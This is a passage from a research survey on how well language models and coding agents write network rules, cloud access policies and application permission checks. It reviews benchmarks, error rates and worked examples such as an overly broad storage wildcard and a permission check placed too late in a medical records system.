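| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 / 11 | 87 / 72 | 66 / 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 / 83 | 76 / 135 | 84 / 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 / 573 | 105 / 154 | 116 / 83 |

The paper's headline result is a drop of more than 30 percentage points in the false-negative rate, to about 3%. Only Claude Haiku comes close, with its rate falling from 39% to 4%. GPT-5-mini improved by 18 points. Gemini missed more conflicts with the tools, but its overall score still rose because it had raised many false alarms without them and now raised fewer. All five models tested are small models from 2025.

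NetInspector compares a request with one existing rule at a time. Zhang and colleagues say that it doesn't cover requests that are safe against each rule separately but unsafe in combination. The shop's maintenance path is probably such a case. Letting the maintenance machine reach the database doesn't contradict the rule that opens the maintenance page, and on its own it doesn't contradict a rule that blocks internet access to the database. The benchmark is also synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues expect more misses in real networks.

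### From written requirements to a running network

In the shop's case no layout exists yet, and the agent has to design one. Qu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TopoIntent*, built a system for this around Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model. It works in steps:

1. The model turns a written request into a list of zones, machines and links.
2. The system finds similar designs in a library of 22 reference layouts, and the model merges them with the request.
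3. The model checks the layout against a list of security safeguards and adds whatever is missing.
4. An emulator called Mininet builds the network out of isolated environments on one computer, installs firewall rules and tries connections.

Qu and colleagues tested their system on 14 requests from finance and government, two sectors they had kept out of its library. When Qwen answered the requests directly, its layouts contained 63% of the kinds of zone in the reference designs. The full system raised this to 76%. Customers rarely ask for a separate management zone, so a model that builds only what the request mentions will leave it out.

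The safeguards come from the CIS Controls, a published list of 153 security measures. Only 22 of them can be checked from a network layout. Qwen's first designs met 78% of the safeguards that applied, and they met 100% after an average of fewer than 1.5 rounds of repair. But Qwen judged its own designs, so the 100% means only that it found nothing more to fix.

Repairs could only add zones, machines and links. Qu and colleagues chose this so that the system would never silently delete something the user had asked for, and they accept that it may add redundant equipment. A more serious problem is that additions can't close an existing path. If a design links the internet straight to the database, adding a firewall elsewhere leaves that link in place, and only the access rules can block it.

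The emulator tests those rules with about 41 connection attempts per layout, some of which should fail. In a comparison of complete systems, one round of feedback from failed tests raised the share of attempts with the right outcome from 78% to 88%. A separate before-and-after measurement shows almost no change, from 87% to 86% with the basic safeguards and from 87% to 89% with the stricter ones. It is therefore uncertain whether the feedback makes the rules much better.

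Qwen also wrote the tests, and the emulator installed rules only for the pairs of machines that the tests named. Any connection missing from the tests would stay open. Even a test from the internet to the shop's database would miss the maintenance path, because each test checks one connection and doesn't simulate an attacker taking over a machine along the way.

Qu and colleagues state several limits. Meeting the 22 safeguards does not mean compliance with the CIS Controls as a whole, and the model's judgements can be wrong. The emulator leaves out stateful firewalls and cloud providers' own controls. The set of requests is small. Some failed tests contradict each other, so a person has to resolve them.

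### Tests that try the connections

Hardly any studies of generated cloud or Kubernetes rules check what the rules let through. One reason, according to Chauhan, is that infrastructure files don't come with tests researchers can run, so studies rely on scanners, as Vargas and colleagues did.

The study closest to a proper test is *NetArena*, by Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025). It uses Google's demonstration shop, which has 11 services and 13 Kubernetes network policies. The researchers break one or two of the policies, for example by removing a permission or adding one that shouldn't exist. An agent then tries to repair them, one command at a time. After each command, a program attempts connections between the services and reports every needed connection that fails and every forbidden one that succeeds. A check like this on the online shop would catch both a blocked backup job and a web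 server that could reach the backup store.

Zhou and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both long out of date. Across this and two other kinds of network task, agents got 24% right on average, and the best got less than 60%. The GPT-4o agents often made risky changes, while others failed to act even when a safe repair existed. The prompt listed which services should communicate, so the agents didn't have to work out which connections the shop needed.

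A model can also work from records of real traffic. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) had models write and tighten network policies using logs of which programs had contacted each other. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.961 when tightening existing policies. Logs supply the local facts that a model otherwise lacks, but only for the period they cover. Logs from the daytime alone won't show the nightly backup, so a policy based on them will block it.

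Other studies are relevant but don't answer the question. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) turns a model's output into firewall rules, but uses Batfish, a program that can simulate a network, only to check the rules' syntax and their references to other items. *NetConfArena* (2026) notes that a device can accept a command and still not behave as intended, so it and *NetAgentBench* (2026) let agents observe a network's state and correct their own configuration. Artificial Analysis (2026) had newer models diagnose Kubernetes failures from saved records, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, scored 40%. In one public task, a network policy was blocking the front end, which produced errors the model could trace, but a policy that allows too much usually produces no errors.

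No published study seems to have asked a model from late 2026 to write the network rules for a new deployment and then checked what an outsider could reach, so the evidence about current models has to come from related tasks.

### Missing facts or weak reasoning

A model may miss a network path because it wasn't given the layout or because it can't trace the connections. The NetInspector results point to a lack of information. Putting the network data in the prompt eliminated 149 of Claude Haiku's 172 misses, before the model had any lookup tools. That prompt also contained step-by-step guidance, which may account for some of the improvement.

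Models also fail when they have the whole layout. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 broken networks of 20 to 754 devices each. Each model received the network map, the configuration files and a list of what had gone wrong, such as traffic that failed to arrive or arrived when it shouldn't have. The analysis tool Batfish then computed how each repaired network would behave. GPT-5.2 did best, but fixed everything without breaking anything else in only 25.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Opus restored less of the intended behaviour but caused less new damage, and made a complete repair in 24.3% of cases.

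The files averaged 16,000 lines per network, and the faults changed less than half a percent of those lines on average. Even so, models almost always did better with all the files than with only the faulty ones, evidently because the other files contained facts needed for the repair. The models couldn't test a repair before submitting it, and all are at least about a year old, so a current agent that could test repairs with Batfish might do much better.

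Hè compared a language model with a solver, a program that applies logical rules exactly. Given the same facts and one attempt, the model answered only a question about a single step between machines, while the solver answered one that required 23 rules and 11 steps. The comparison covers four questions and an unnamed model, so it is only an illustration.

Hè also ran a larger experiment, in which agents had to locate faults in an emulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.672 alone, 0.710 with a set of rules describing network behaviour in its prompt, and 0.757 when it could query a solver that applied those rules. Slightly less than half of the gain came from having the rules as text, and the rest from leaving the reasoning to the solver. The faults were breakdowns, not security holes, but finding either kind involves tracing effects from one machine to the next.

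The newest models are probably better at determining what can reach what. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra worked their way through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, although there they could test each connection instead of inferring it from the rules. A current model given all the rules for a shop's five machines can probably trace the paths between them. The greater risk is that it never collects the rules or doesn't check the paths at all.

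In a company with thousands of machines, it makes more sense for the model to gather the rules and for a program to search them. Hè proposes having a model write logical rules from the network's records, while a second process looks for recorded behaviour that contradicts them. The resulting description agreed with behaviour it had not been built on 97.4% of the time, but only 41% without the second process. Hè warns that an outdated description is worse than none, because it can show a connection as blocked after somebody has opened it.

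Even after a perfect search, someone who knows how the shop works has to decide which path to close. The search would list both the path through the web server and the path through the maintenance machine as routes from the internet to the customer records.

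## Writing access policies with no more permission than needed

Network rules control which machines can connect, but an attacker can still misuse an allowed connection. When the shop's web server requests the database password from the secrets manager, AWS first checks that the request comes from the web server, which is *authentication*. AWS then checks whether the web server may have that password, which is *authorisation*. An access policy contains the rules for authorisation. An intruder who takes over the web server passes authentication, because the requests do come from that server, so the policy has to limit the damage the intruder can do.

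A policy works if it grants every permission the program needs. Least privilege also requires that it grant no others. A policy that allows everything always works, so it is a tempting fix for a permission error.

### A policy as a set of requests

A request consists of a sender, an action, a resource and sometimes a circumstance, such as the time of day. AWS allows a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. A policy can therefore be treated as the set of requests it allows, and two policies with different wording are equivalent if those sets are the same.

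Let *G* be the set that a generated policy allows and *I* the set that the owner intends. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, compare two policies by looking for requests that belong to one set and not the other:

| In *G* but not *I* | In *I* but not *G* | The generated policy is |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Correct |
| Some | None | Too permissive |
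| None | Some | Too strict |
| Some | Some | Incomparable with the intended one |

An incomparable policy allows some requests it shouldn't and blocks some it should allow. Users will complain about the blocked requests, and adding permissions to fix those leaves the excess permissions in place.

A program can make this comparison exactly by translating both policies into logical formulas and using a solver to search for a request that only one of them allows. If there is none, the policies agree on every possible request, not just the ones somebody thought to test.

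### One wildcard too wide

Suppose a company wants its developers to read the files in a storage bucket called `project-data`. The right policy allows them to read `project-data/*`, where the asterisk is a *wildcard* that stands for any string of characters. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, give the example of a model that writes `project-*` instead. On AWS, the rule would look like this:

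```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::project-*"
}
```

If the company has other buckets with similar names, the two policies give different answers:

| File a developer asks to read | With `project-data/*` | With `project-*` |
|---|---|---|
| `project-data/plan.txt` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `project-payroll/salaries.csv` | Blocked | Allowed |
| `project-backups/customers.sql` | Blocked | Allowed |
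| `marketing/logo.png` | Blocked | Blocked |

The generated policy is too permissive, and it will also cover any future bucket whose name starts with `project-`. If the model had written `project-*/reports/*`, the policy would have been incomparable with the right one, meaning too strict in some ways and too permissive in others. It would have blocked `project-data/plan.txt` and allowed any reports in the payroll bucket.

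As with the shop, an ordinary test of the developers' program passes with either policy. More tests like it wouldn't reveal the excess permissions, because these only allow requests that the program doesn't make, such as one for the payroll file. To find them, someone has to try one of those requests or compare the policy with a statement of what the company intended.

### Policies written from lists and descriptions

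In their 2025 study of policy synthesis, Vatsa and colleagues had GPT-4, now long out of date, write AWS policies from three kinds of instruction. In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote 100 policies from lists of specific requests to allow or deny. All the policies were valid, and on average they correctly allowed or denied 83.82% of the listed requests. GPT-4 did worse when the lists were long and varied.

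That score is less impressive than it looks because each list had 30 to 150 requests to allow but only 5 to 20 to deny. At the middle of both ranges, a policy that allowed everything would have decided about 88% of requests correctly. The average also doesn't show how many errors allowed a request that should have been denied.

The second experiment used 47 existing policies, 40 of them from AWS user forums. A software engineer described each one loosely in plain English, and GPT-4 tried to recreate it from the description. Most of the results were incomparable with the originals, and manual inspection showed they were too broad. In the third experiment, the engineer described the same policies in a fixed syntax, with lines such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`. From these descriptions, GPT-4 wrote a more precise policy in most cases.

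Some of the errors in the second experiment came from the descriptions. One prompt mentions "the public bucket" without giving its name, so no one could have written the correct policy without guessing. People had also posted many of the forum policies because they needed help, so the originals may not have matched what their owners wanted.

### Errors despite precise instructions

In their later neurosymbolic study, Vatsa and colleagues tried to avoid vague descriptions. They had a model explain an existing AWS policy in words, then rebuild the policy from its own explanation in a fresh session. They did this with 587 policies, most of them variations on 41 originals, and used a solver to compare each rebuilt policy with the one the model had explained.

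Most of the reasoning models rebuilt between 86.4% and 93.7% of the policies correctly, with xAI's older Grok 3 doing best. A Claude model rebuilt only 36.0% correctly, although it explained the policies well. Models without reasoning rebuilt 15.4% to 45.8% correctly. Vatsa and colleagues conclude that models make subtle errors even when the specification is precise. But an explanation can leave out a detail, so some of the failures may have come from the explanations rather than the rebuilding.

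The models did worse when they had to say what a policy allows. Given a policy and 20 requests, half of which it allowed, the reasoning models were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It seems that a model can explain a policy's structure and reproduce it from the explanation without being able to work out the policy's effects.

People also find access policies hard to interpret. In the same study, 41 software engineers and graduate students read policies in AWS's own format. Only 25 correctly listed everything one policy allowed, and only 16 recognized that a rewritten policy removed no access. All 41 got the first task right when a tool computed what the policy allowed and a model put the result into a shorter form, but they had already seen the task once.

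*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes errors Claude makes when translating single sentences into Rego, a widely used policy language. "The assigned nurse" may become any nurse, and a condition such as "for their team" may disappear, but the code still compiles. Of five sentences that restricted people to their own records, a direct translation kept the restriction in only two. Five of eight policies that needed an active deny rule lacked one. That omission is less urgent because Rego policies normally deny everything by default, so it matters only if another rule allows the same request. These samples are very small, but the first two errors, like the wide wildcard, extend a specific permission to a whole group.

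### Agreeing on the target first

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers draw a pessimistic conclusion, which they call a paradox. If an administrator can specify a policy completely, existing tools can compile it without a language model, but if the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's policy against. Their argument omits a third option, in which a model proposes an interpretation and a person corrects it. People can often recognise a wrong rule that they wouldn't have thought to exclude in advance.

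Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, built a system like this for Cedar, Amazon's policy language. A model turns each sentence of the requirements into a short condition, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects it. From the approved conditions, the system calculates a *floor*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a *ceiling*, the most it may allow. Requests that the requirements leave open fall between the two. A model then writes the policy, and a solver looks for a request that violates the floor or the ceiling. If it finds one, the model receives that request and an instruction to loosen or tighten the policy.

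OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, one of the newest models tested on this task, wrote policies for 200 cases with a known correct answer. When it wrote directly from the requirements, its policy was equivalent to the correct one in 132 cases (66.0%). With AutoCedar, the number rose to 178 (89.0%). Of the remaining 22 runs, three didn't finish and 19 produced policies that satisfied their targets, but the targets were wrong. In 16 of those 19, the only fault was a floor that required the policy to allow something the correct policy denies. The solver can check a policy against its targets, but someone still has to make sure the targets are correct, and Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with human reviewers. Their requirements were also more explicit than real documents usually are.

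A target can also be wrong because its vocabulary can't express the intended rule. In one of their examples, a musician wants to let band members download tracks from a new album. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. To write the intended rule, the model first has to record which band made the album and who belongs to that band. No later check can detect the mistake, because the floor and the ceiling use the same vocabulary.

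Vocabulary made a large difference on requirements from a healthcare system. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policy directly, its general categories could express 189 test requests, but the policy decided only 51 of them correctly. With AutoCedar, its policy decided 179 of 181 correctly.

### Evidence scattered through a project

Many projects have no list of requirements for anyone to approve. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online bookstore. Its documentation says that publishers may view their own books, but not what makes a book theirs. The code records a publisher's username as the owner of each book. A comment elsewhere adds that a publisher called Dante may also see one of William's books. A model needs all three pieces of information to write the policy.

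Their system, Reparo, works in four steps:

1. A search program picks out the code, comments and documentation that seem relevant to access.
2. Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes a policy from this evidence, without seeing the developers' own policy. The policy language's official validator returns any errors for repair.
3. GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.2 reads the same evidence and writes test requests, each with an expected decision and the lines that support it.
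4. Reparo runs the tests. If the policy and a test disagree, the model that wrote the test checks the evidence again and may correct the test.

Mostofa and colleagues tried this on 228 public projects in three policy languages. Two people then checked 130 of the tests for each language:

| Language | Projects | Policies valid after repair | Policy agrees with tests | Checked tests that were correct |
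|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 75 | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 53 | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 100 | 99–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

The ranges cover the different pairs of models. Writing valid policies is clearly no longer the difficult part. Agreement was highest where decisions were simple. In OpenFGA, 81.9% of the tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of those in Cedar and Rego depended on six or more. Writing and testing a policy took about five minutes per project and cost between $0.55 and $1.57.

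A policy can pass its tests and still be wrong, because a model wrote the tests too. One bookstore test expected the policy to block a user, but the policy allowed the request. The policy was right, because a comment granted that user access to the book and the model that wrote the test had misread it. Reparo corrected the test because of the disagreement. If both models had misread the comment in the same way, the test would have passed. Using models from different companies makes this less likely, but it doesn't help if the comment is out of date.

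Even combined, the two models' tests exercised only about 71% to 83% of a policy's rules, relations or lines, depending on the language and the model that wrote the policy. The tests would not detect an overly broad rule in the untested part.

In a photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let one named user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. Reparo's version let any logged-in user view it and passed every test. Mostofa and colleagues count this as a useful generalisation, and the album's name suggests they may be right. But the new policy admits people the old one excluded, and we can't tell from the test results whether the owner wanted that.

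Mostofa and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 Cedar projects, removing some of the evidence to see which kinds matter. Agreement was 91.9% with all the evidence, 63.8% with code alone and 57.9% with documentation alone. These figures overstate the value of combining sources, because the tests came from the full evidence and a policy written from less of it was bound to miss some rules. The partial results are also inconsistent, since code and documentation together scored 55.9%, lower than either one alone.

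### How much excess people grant

The developers' own policies weren't a reliable standard for these projects. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of them failed the official validator, depending on the language. However, a failure doesn't always mean the rules are wrong. One large monitoring project failed only because a configuration file was missing.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) measured excess permissions in 789 public applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs individual functions on demand without the developer having to manage a server. The paper's tool reads the code, works out which AWS actions each function calls, and compares these with the actions that the developers' policy allows.

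It found unnecessary permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The average application had 683 and needed 2.4, but wildcards account for most of that gap. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their list of actions had 2,878 permissions on average, compared with about 15 for the others. Seven applications allowed every action on every resource in the account.

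One task-management application had a single policy for its five functions. The policy granted six permissions, although each function needed only one. The function that lists tasks could therefore also delete them, as could an intruder who took it over. Sharing one policy among all functions saves work and doesn't cause anything to fail, and 88.6% of applications did it.

The 47.7% covers only unnecessary actions, so it leaves out policies that allow the right action on too many resources, as `project-*` does. Yeboah-Duako and Datta separately found wildcards in resource names in 79.8% of applications, although some of these wildcards are reasonable, such as one that covers a single folder.

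The tool can also misjudge what a program needs, because it misses calls made through some third-party libraries. Yeboah-Duako and Datta checked this by running four of the applications with the reduced policies. They found that the reduction had really broken one of the 31 functions, because the tool had missed such a call.

People therefore set a low standard, and models have learned from public code like this. It is unknown whether models do better or worse, because none of these studies compared the excess permissions that people and models grant for the same application. The sample comes from public projects, so it may not represent company systems. Because it was collected in October 2025, coding tools may have written some of the policies.

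A model can use a tool, rather than its own judgement, to work out which permissions a program needs. AWS (2025) released IAM Policy Autopilot, a free tool that coding agents such as Claude Code can call. It analyses an application's code and produces a first policy for the developer to refine. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026), since August 2026 it has also been able to work from a Terraform plan, which lets it cover the permissions needed to deploy an application. The analysis follows fixed rules, so the same code should give the same policy. But because the analysis is based on what the code does, the policy may include permission to erase customer records if the shop's web server contains a leftover function that erases them.

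*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, tightens an existing policy based on the application's access history. This can remove permissions that a program has never used, but Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that logs miss code that hasn't run yet. As with network policies based on traffic logs, the tightened policy could block a rare but necessary job, such as restoring the shop's database.

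## Finding and applying a project's own permission rules

Cloud policies limit what the shop's programs may do, but they can't control which customer may see which order, because every customer's request reaches the database through the same web server with the same role. The application's code has to enforce that. An agent that adds a page to the shop therefore needs to find the project's existing rules about who may use such a page.

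### Why a permission check is harder than a bounds check

A *bounds check* stops a program from reading or writing past the end of a block of memory. The right check follows from the size of the block and would be much the same in any program. Nothing comparable determines the right permission check. Suppose an agent writes this function for the shop:

```python
@app.get("/orders/<order_id>")
@login_required
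def show_order(order_id):
    return orders.find(order_id)
```

A bug in an online shop might let anyone with an account see any order by changing the number in the web address. A coding agent could fix this by letting only the customer who placed an order view it, but that would lock out any support staff who answer questions about orders. The project may already have a function called `can_view_order` that covers both customers and support staff, perhaps in a file the agent has never opened.

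*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an access-control flaw as any request that the code allows but the intended policy denies. A repair has to block those requests without blocking any legitimate ones. Cloud access policies require the same comparison between allowed and intended access, but for web applications a solver usually has no written policy to work from. Liu and colleagues note that the source code is often the only real specification, and that the same access can be a flaw in one application and normal behaviour in another.

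Permission checks take many forms. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists comparisons with an object's owner, database queries that return only the caller's rows, and calls to a permission function deep inside another part of the program. A check may also be attached to a web address in a file far from the code it protects.

Yang and colleagues found an ineffective permission check in a business-intelligence platform that lets users delete their access tokens. Before deleting a token, the code uses a permission library to check whether the user may delete it. But the code gives the library the user's own identity as the token's owner instead of looking up the real owner, so the check always passes. Anyone who learns another person's token identifier can delete that token. When the researchers showed a model the code and asked for authorisation flaws, it reported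 none.

The paper also tested the model on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Working alone, the model flagged 46.7% of the vulnerable versions. The paper's own system flagged 85.2% with the same model, because a program with fixed rules had to confirm each check before the system accepted it.

### Testing whether a model finds the rule

In those tests, models were asked for flaws. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models write the right check when nobody mentions security, and how much this depends on the code they see. Its benchmark, CASE-BENCH, has 145 tasks based on 144 publicly recorded flaws in 51 open-source projects. Each task uses the project as it stood just before the flaw was repaired, with the code that the repair later changed removed, typically about ten lines. The model had to write the missing code from a description of what it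 should do and who would use it. The description did not mention any attack or defence.

The researchers then built the project and ran functional tests and an *exploit test*, which attacks the running program through the original flaw. The *secure pass rate* is the share of attempts that pass every functional test and resist the attack, averaged over the tasks. Code that refuses every request scores zero because it fails the functional tests. A reviewer also wrote an alternative solution for each task before seeing the real repair. These solutions passed both kinds of test in 143 tasks, so the tests rarely reject a sound solution for differing from the real repair.

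Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B, made three attempts at each task. All six are older than the strongest models on sale in December 2026. They always received the file with the gap in it, and Yu and colleagues compared 13 ways of choosing further code from the project. Eleven of these aim at making the result work, for example by finding similar code or following the file's imports. The other two aim at security:

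- CodeGuarder adds general security knowledge taken from databases of known flaws.
- Source-sink slicing traces the path from a user's input to a sensitive operation, such as a database write, and returns the code along the path with the conditions that decide whether a request gets through.

For comparison, the models also received the relevant rules and code paths as chosen by human experts. The table gives the secure pass rates:

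| What the model saw besides the file | Access control (25 tasks) | Memory safety (65 tasks) | All 145 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| Code from the best ordinary method | 2.9% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Code and general security knowledge | 3.1% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| The path and its conditions | 9.3% | 19.9% | 18.1% |
| The relevant rules, chosen by experts | 17.6% | 26.2% | 24.8% |

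In 450 access-control attempts under each condition, the models wrote 9 secure versions from the file alone and 79 with the rules supplied. General security knowledge helped with memory errors, where the same precautions apply in many programs, but barely helped with permissions. Tracing the path produced almost half as much improvement over the file alone as the experts' choice did.

Giving the models more code did not work as well as giving them the relevant code. With about 118,000 tokens of the project, they wrote working code more often than with the file alone, but their secure pass rate was slightly lower, at 12.1%. A general reminder to write secure code raised the secure pass rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

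The strongest evidence that the rule itself matters comes from an experiment by Yu and colleagues. When they removed the policy from the experts' selection and left the rest, the secure pass rate on access-control tasks fell by 11.3 points. In the same experiment across all task types, most of the loss remained when they replaced the removed part with irrelevant code of the same length, so the shorter prompt can't explain it. Models also seem to recognise checks partly by name, since giving a check a neutral name throughout the project lowered scores on web tasks by 4.6 points.

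A rate of 17.6% is still low for models that were given the rule. The tasks are harder than everyday work, because programmers had already made a mistake in every one, and the sample favours flaws that the researchers could reproduce. But missing information can't explain all the failures, and one of the tasks shows another cause.

### A permission check in a medical records system

OpenEMR is an open-source system for patient records. Before a fix in 2022, any logged-in user, whatever their job, could amend a patient's record through `add_edit_amendments.php`. The project already had a permission for amendments, which `demographics.php` checks before showing the amendments section of a patient's page.

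The rest of the code was misleading. The file the model had to complete checked a different permission, and only to decide how to draw the form. Two closely related pages, which list and print amendments, had no permission checks.

The six models made 18 attempts under each condition. They produced no secure versions when given only the file. The ordinary methods led to at most three secure versions each, because they favoured related pages that lacked permission checks, and the models imitated those pages. The best of these methods found `demographics.php` but placed it after the pages without checks.

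With general security knowledge, the models produced one secure version. Some attempts checked only that the user had logged in, which did not stop the attacker, who had also logged in. Others required administrator rights, which blocked the clinician in the functional tests. Both checks would be sensible in some applications, but neither matched OpenEMR's own rule.

Tracing the request from the form to the database led to the right permission, and 6 of the 18 attempts were secure. With the experts' selection, 12 were. Four more used the right permission too late, as in the first of these simplified versions:

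```python
# Too late
save_amendment(request)
if not allowed(user, "patients", "amendment"):
    show_error()

# In time
if not allowed(user, "patients", "amendment"):
    show_error()
else:
    save_amendment(request)
```

Both versions show an unauthorised user an error page, but the first changes the medical record before showing it. A reviewer who searches the file for the permission's name will find it in both versions.

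Yu and colleagues chose this case because the conditions differed more on it than on any other access-control task. The overall pattern doesn't depend on it, since without it the access-control rates would be about 2.3% for the best ordinary method, 8.3% for tracing the path and 15.5% for the experts' selection. Similar code can also help. In another task, a program for reading GIF images had to reject a width of zero. One search method happened to find the check in the code for reading another image format, and GPT-5.4 copied it and wrote secure code every time.

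### What agents look for

In those experiments, a fixed method chose the code. Yu and colleagues also tested agents, which can search for code themselves. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the open-source SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each attempted all 145 tasks three times. The agents could read and run the whole project, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task.

The agents read 16 to 26 times as much of the project as a fixed method supplied, and they wrote working code more often. Their secure pass rates were 16.1% to 18.4%, about the same as the best ordinary method achieved with the same models. The relevant *safeguard*, meaning existing project code that states or enforces the security rule, appeared in only 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks where the project also contained a similar piece of insecure code, the agents came across that code in 43% to 51% of runs.

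The searches help explain this. Only 9% included a security concept, while 71% included something functional, such as a file format. Counting every search with a security purpose, however worded, raised the share to 13%. An agent adding the shop's order page would presumably search for "order" and find other order pages, which may not contain the rule.

Finding the safeguard wasn't enough either, as 41% of the runs that found it didn't use it:

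| What happened in the run | Secure pass rate |
|---|---|
| The agent saw the safeguard and used it | 34.5% |
| The agent saw the safeguard and didn't use it | 15.8% |
| The agent never saw the safeguard | 12.7% |

These are correlations, because the runs in which the model saw the safeguard weren't chosen at random. A project with one clearly named permission function makes the rule easier both to find and to apply correctly. Using the safeguard is also part of what makes a solution correct. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Yu and colleagues still found that runs in which the model saw the safeguard had about 2.4 times the odds of a secure result, but the runs may have differed in ways they didn't measure.

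Overall, agents that saw the safeguard produced secure code in about 27% of runs. Even if seeing it caused the whole improvement, an agent that always found it would still fail on most of these tasks. Of the four stages of understanding, agents often failed at both finding the local fact and applying the rule. The agent results cover every type of flaw, with no separate figures for permissions.

The test was less like normal work because the agents could edit only the missing region, although in 51 tasks the real repair had also changed other files. Every task had a secure solution inside the region. But an agent free to edit other files might have added one shared check for a whole group of pages.

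### When somebody points out the flaw

Models do much better when they are told which rule is missing. Liu and colleagues gave models descriptions of 46 real access-control flaws in six web applications and asked for repairs. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repaired an average of 37.68% of the flaws in a single attempt. Two simple aids raised this to 66.03%, one by dealing with repairs that couldn't be inserted into the project and the other by helping the model find the relevant code. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, did best, repairing 78.99%.

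One of the repairs also fixed a second flaw, which had gone unnoticed for more than three years in Apache InLong, a data-transfer system. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from CASE-BENCH, because most of the models are newer and the flaws are different. Still, a description of the flaw shows the model that permissions matter and roughly where to look, which the agents in CASE-BENCH most often failed to work out.

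Searching for unreported flaws is harder. *ABSENTIA* (Arlindo L., 2026) gave agents a map from each web address in an application to the code behind it, so they could go through the addresses systematically. The agents found 19 of 30 published access-control flaws. A model that checked the agents' findings confirmed only 51% of them.

### Why scanners and attacks disagree

The secure pass rates depend on exploit tests, which take a lot of work to write. Yu and colleagues measured what a cheaper method would have shown by running two code scanners, CodeQL and Joern, on all 28,984 working answers from the main experiment:

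| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner found nothing | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Scanner raised an alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The two methods gave different results for 36.8% of the answers. The scanners missed 40% of the code that the attack broke and flagged 27% of the code that resisted it.

A scanner searches for known patterns, so it can detect that a check exists more easily than it can verify that the check is right. For example, it may miss a limit that is off by one. To verify a permission check, it would need the rule that amending a record requires the amendment permission and not just a login. Exploit tests can miss flaws too, because they try only the attacks that somebody wrote. On 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues added three variations of each attack, and these broke 7.3% of the code that had resisted the original. Some of the scanners' 1,901 extra alarms may therefore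 be correct.

The choice of test also affects which method looks best. CodeGuarder was among the best methods when the code was checked with scanners, but source-sink slicing did better in the exploit tests. A study that used only scanners would have scored code higher for containing things that look like defences.

Before CASE-BENCH, *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested programs with attacks instead of scanners for similar reasons, and because a scanner has to support each programming language separately. Eleven models, all long out of date, wrote server programs for 392 tasks, and attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. Each program was new and standalone, so the models had no existing permission rules to find.

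*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did use existing projects and reached a conclusion similar to CASE-BENCH's. Extra code from the project helped five older models write working Java but hardly made it more secure. CodeQL checked the code for security flaws, and other models reviewed its alarms. The review removed many false alarms but couldn't catch flaws that CodeQL had missed. The result is also weak evidence about permissions, because 56.2% of the 105 tasks concern untrusted text in log files.

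A small experiment with somewhat newer models shows the difference for permissions more directly. In *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write server programs for five tasks, including one about user roles. Code scanners found mainly configuration problems, but Khan's manual attacks exposed serious faults in the programs' logic. DeepSeek's programs built most reliably but were the most vulnerable, and some let users access other users' objects.

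### Learning the wrong rule from nearby code

The unguarded pages in OpenEMR misled the models because they looked like good examples. In CASE-BENCH, adding one insecure example to the experts' selection raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the selection still included the correct safeguard. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 percentage points.

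Sun and colleagues, whose agents copied flaws from surrounding code, tested for incorrect authorisation in only 14 of their 24 types of web application. When they made the existing applications insecure in one respect at a time, the largest increases in copied flaws involved poorly protected credentials, access to files outside the intended folder, and malicious scripts in web pages, rather than authorisation. The much larger effect in C and C++ projects concerned only memory errors, so it doesn't show how often agents copy a missing permission check.

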